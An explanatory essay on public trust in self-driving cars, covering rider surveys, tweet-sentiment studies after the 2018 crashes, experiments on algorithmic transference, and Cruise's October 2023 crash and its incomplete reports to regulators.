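Asking the same people before and after a ride is a better method. *The effect of ride experience on changing opinions toward autonomous vehicle safety* did this with real vehicles and looked for traits associated with a change of opinion after a successful ride. This method removes the differences between riders and non-riders, but people who agree to take part may be easier to persuade than those who refuse. The best test would be to offer free rides to randomly chosen residents and later survey everyone in the draw, including those who turned the offer down.

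One good ride may not be a sound reason to change one's mind either. At the human crash rate in Waymo's benchmark, a five-mile trip with an average driver has about a one in 53,000 chance of ending in an injury crash, so almost any taxi would complete the trip without one. A passenger can learn from the ride whether the car brakes smoothly and gives cyclists room, but has to rely on crash data to know whether it is safer than a human driver.

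It would also be worth studying how riders behave in their own cars afterwards. Someone who has read a book in the back of a Waymo might better understand why a Level 2 car is different, or might pay less attention to the road when they drive.

### Does distrust spread from one system to another?

Two deaths in March 2018 look like a natural test of how a failure in one kind of system affects trust in the other. Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg on March 18, and Walter Huang's Tesla, a Level 2 car, crashed five days later. In *Effects of the autonomous vehicle crashes on public perception of the technology*, Penmetsa, Sheinidashtegol and colleagues (2021) collected 1.7 million tweets from the 15 days before and after the crashes. The negative share of tweets about "self-driving" or "autonomous" technology rose from 14% to 46%, compared with a rise from 19% to 30% for tweets about Uber.

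The larger rise for the general terms suggests that people blamed the technology as well as the company. But the crashes were so close together that the tweets can't show how much of the reaction was to the Tesla crash. A tweet that only reports a death may also count as negative, even if its writer's opinion of the technology hasn't changed.

Surveys from that spring have the same timing problem. *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (Korosec, 2018) reports that the share of American drivers too afraid to ride in a driverless vehicle rose from 63% in December to 73% in April, though it had been 78% in early 2017. *Automated Vehicle Failure* (Tapiro, Wyman and colleagues, 2022) uses a survey of 1,409 people that was already under way when Uber's car hit Herzberg. Trust fell and then recovered in about a month, but people's sense of how safe the vehicles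 were had not recovered when the survey ended on April 30.

Tweets seem at first to show distrust spreading from driver assistance to autonomous vehicles. In *The Impact of Autonomous Vehicle Accidents on Public Sentiment*, Sauvayre, Gable and colleagues (2024) analysed about 508,000 emotional tweets about autonomous vehicles from 2012 to 2021. Average sentiment was positive until June 2016 and negative afterwards. They attribute the change to a fatal Autopilot crash that May, and a further fall to the Tempe crash.

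However, the average could have fallen because people talked less about Google and more about Tesla, without anyone thinking less of robotaxis. Google dominated the earlier discussion, and tweets about it scored 0.02 on a scale from −1 to +1. Tesla dominated the later discussion, and tweets about it scored −0.18. *The autonomous vehicle social network* (Jefferson and McDonald, 2019) reports a similar change of subject after another Tesla crash, when the most frequent words in the conversation went from "amazon" and "startup" to "autopilot" and "vehicle".

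The most direct test found no evidence that distrust spreads from one kind of system to the other. In 2021 the polling company Morning Consult asked people whether they trusted autonomous vehicles, told them about Tesla's crashes and the federal investigation of Autopilot, then asked again. The share who did rose by one percentage point, within the margin of error, according to Ohio State University's *Nearly Half the Public Thinks Autonomous Vehicles Are Less Safe*. Many respondents may already have known about the crashes, so the poll doesn't rule out that the crashes had affected their trust earlier. The poll also used a paragraph of text, which is much less vivid than a week of television news about a death.

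#### Experiments on other kinds of AI

Stronger experimental evidence comes from outside transport. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments with 3,724 participants on AI that governments use, for example to calculate benefits or detect fraud. Participants who learned that one algorithm had failed expected another algorithm to fail too. They also generalized from one person's failure to another person, but less strongly.

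Longoni and colleagues think the reason is that people see AI systems as a group of outsiders who are all much alike. In one survey, 300 people rated from 1 to 7 how much they belonged to the same group as various humans and algorithms. The humans averaged 5.34 and the algorithms 1.86. An experiment that drew attention to the differences between AI systems also supported this explanation.

If the same happens with cars, a Tesla crash would damage Waymo's reputation more than one bad taxi driver damages another driver's. But people may think about cars differently from benefits software. They can see a car, know its brand and perhaps own one, which should make it easier to tell two systems apart.

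Another set of experiments is relevant to both mistakes. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024), people assume that what is hard for a human is hard for an AI, so they conclude too much when an AI fails at a task humans find easy or succeeds at one they find difficult. People may dismiss the whole technology when a car hits a parked lorry, which any learner driver could avoid. If a car copes with San Francisco's traffic, which many drivers dread, its passengers may assume that it can easily spot a parked lorry. However, these experiments concern what people infer about a single AI, and do not show that people apply the same inference to a different car.

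The research lacks an experiment that varies only the level of automation. Researchers could give randomly chosen people the same crash report, with the car described as Level 2 in one version and Level 4 in the other, and then ask how much they trust each kind of system. To test for the more dangerous mistake, trusting driver assistance too much because robotaxis do well, they could show Level 2 owners a film of a robotaxi performing well and record how often the owners looked away from the road the following week. The AAA Foundation is developing surveys that ask about driver assistance and existing robotaxis in more depth, which should at least produce better figures on opinion.

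### The Cruise crash

The Cruise crash of October 2023 shows why the source of distrust matters. At about 9:29 pm on October 2, a woman was crossing against a red light at 5th and Market Streets in San Francisco. A Nissan with a human driver hit her and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet. The Nissan's driver fled.

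Before the impact, the Cruise car had correctly tracked both the woman and the Nissan. But Cruise explained in January 2024 that the car misclassified the collision as a side impact, so it pulled over when it should have made an emergency stop. It did not detect that she was underneath, and a map error kept it from recognising that it was already in the outermost lane. Pulling over, which was meant to make the car safe, injured her further.

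#### What Cruise left out

The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated Cruise's response for Cruise and GM, and Cruise (2024) released its report. The first news stories blamed the robotaxi and didn't mention the Nissan. Executives became preoccupied with correcting them, and had a 14-second video that showed the Nissan hitting the woman but not the robotaxi dragging her. Shortly after midnight, Cruise's press team drafted a statement that the robotaxi had stopped immediately after the impact, which the team did not yet know was false.

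At 3:45 am an engineering director posted in Cruise's emergency chat that the car had moved again, and he confirmed to a colleague that he believed the woman had been underneath. By 6:28 am employees had a link to a 45-second video that showed the dragging. More than 100 of them knew about it before the company briefed officials that day. Cruise planned to play the video and let it "speak for itself", so nobody pointed out the dragging in the main briefings.

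| Audience | What Cruise told or showed them |
|---|---|
| Reporters | A video that ended before the robotaxi hit the woman, which Cruise did not correct after learning of the dragging |
| NHTSA | A video call in which the dragging was not mentioned and that part of the video failed to play; the full video later that day; written reports on October 3 and 11 that left the dragging out |
| California DMV | The full video, according to Cruise's staff, or only part of it, according to the DMV |
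| California Public Utilities Commission | A phone call saying that the car had stopped immediately |
| San Francisco's police, fire and transport agencies | The full video and a discussion of the dragging, according to Cruise's staff |

The account of the phone call comes from a sworn statement filed with the California Public Utilities Commission (2023), which regulates paid passenger services. According to the statement, Cruise did not offer to share any video, but Cruise's employees told Quinn Emanuel that they had offered and the commission had declined.

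Quinn Emanuel found no proof that Cruise had meant to mislead regulators, and blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude. It did not interview the regulators, and it could not establish which video the DMV had seen. Cruise gave NHTSA the full video on the first day, which is evidence against a plan to hide the dragging from that agency altogether.

In November 2024 Cruise made a more serious admission, accepting responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). NHTSA had required a written account of what happened after the crash, and sending a video did not excuse Cruise from providing one. Cruise did not describe the dragging in a report to the agency until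 November 3, 2023, a month after the crash.

#### The penalties and the end of the service

On October 24, 2023, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and public service, but let it continue testing with safety drivers. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives grounds for the decision including that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information, either of which could have been a reason to act on its own.

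Cruise then stopped its driverless service nationwide and recalled its fleet. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and another founder resigned in November. In December the company laid off 900 people, about a quarter of its staff, according to SiliconANGLE (2024).

The fines were small for a company of Cruise's size. The utilities commission imposed its maximum of $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days on which Cruise withheld information, Claims Journal (2024) reported. NHTSA imposed $1.5 million and the criminal case added $500,000. The fines totaled about $2.1 million, while Cruise's operating loss in 2023 was $3.48 billion. Cruise also paid the injured woman $8 million in a settlement, according to SFist (2024).

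NHTSA's *Consent Order*, signed in September 2024, required Cruise to report its mileage in each postal area, its significant software changes and its known traffic violations. The agency does not routinely get this information from other companies. The order was to last two years, but GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis less than three months after it was signed. ABC News' *GM to retreat from robotaxis* reports that GM cited the time and money the business would need and an increasingly competitive market. The loss of permits and public trust probably made the investment harder to justify, but Cruise was losing billions of dollars a year, so GM might have closed the service anyway.

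### Distrust that a company earns

Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, objected to the idea that Cruise needed to "rebuild" trust, because it assumed the company had earned trust before. He distinguished being trusted from being trustworthy, and thought the worst part of the affair was Cruise's failure to tell the public the whole truth. He also worried that people would remember only that a driverless car had dragged a pedestrian, and forget the human driver who hit her and fled.

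After a crash in October 2023, Cruise publicised the facts that helped it and left out the most damaging one. People who stopped believing Cruise's safety claims for this reason were not confusing one product with another. The omission was a weaker reason to distrust Waymo's claims, because Waymo had not written Cruise's reports. But it gave the public a good reason to want independent checks on every company, since it showed that a robotaxi operator could leave a serious fact out of a mandatory report.

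The crash seems a weaker reason to change one's opinion of Super Cruise, GM's driver-assistance system, because that system does not pull driverless cars over after a collision. But GM owned both businesses, and Smith pointed out that Quinn Emanuel revealed almost nothing about GM's part in the response. It would therefore have been more reasonable to doubt GM's candour than Super Cruise's software.

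Some members of the public did tell the companies apart. In *Navigating autonomous vehicle crashes*, Testa, Ciacci and colleagues studied 29 posts by Cruise on the social network X and 433 replies. Cruise's first posts blamed the Nissan's driver, and from November it posted nothing for months. In the replies, people asked for honesty and the full video, and some praised Waymo or Tesla instead. They classed 59% of the replies as positive, but people who reply to a company's posts don't represent the public as a whole, and the software used to class the replies scores individual words, so it can easily miss sarcasm.

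The DMV also distinguished between the companies, since its order applied only to Cruise, but legislation is less selective. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, shortly before a House subcommittee considered the SELF DRIVE Act. Legis1's *House Markup Hearing Advances 12 Auto Safety Bills* (2026) describes the crash as adding urgency to the debate. The bill passed by 12 votes to 11 on party lines, so the crash may not have changed any votes. If it had, it would have affected the rules for every robotaxi company but not those for Level 2 systems, which the bill leaves out.

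### When shared distrust is reasonable

Some of this spread can be reasonable, because a fault in one product can be evidence about the other. Driver assistance and robotaxis both use cameras and neural networks to recognise what is on the road, and sometimes the same company makes both. Tesla wants to use one software base for its two products. When GM closed its robotaxi business, Cruise, it combined Cruise's engineers with its own team to work on driver assistance and, eventually, fully autonomous personal cars (GM, 2024).

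How far the distrust should extend depends on what went wrong:

| Cause of the failure | What else deserves a closer look |
|---|---|
| A Level 2 driver stopped watching the road | Other Level 2 cars with similar driver monitoring |
| The cameras could not cope with sun glare | Any car, supervised or driverless, with the same cameras and software |
| A robotaxi pulled over with a person underneath | Other robotaxis, because they also have to decide when it is safe to move after a crash |
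| The company withheld facts from a regulator | All of that company's safety claims |

The objection is therefore strongest for two products from one company and weakest for two companies with different sensors and software. Longoni and colleagues make a similar point about governments, whose algorithms often come from unrelated suppliers and so are probably not much alike. The public usually can't apply these distinctions on the day of a crash, because investigators may take months to establish the cause and the company may redact it. Until the cause is known, it is reasonable for people to be wary of similar systems, as long as they are willing to change their minds once it is.

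The same reasoning is more dangerous when it starts from a success. Tesla's driverless taxis in Austin work in an area the company has chosen, with remote staff to help them, while a private Model Y still relies on its owner to take over when needed. But because the taxis and private cars share software, an owner might conclude from the taxis' success that the Model Y can drive itself while the owner reads a message.
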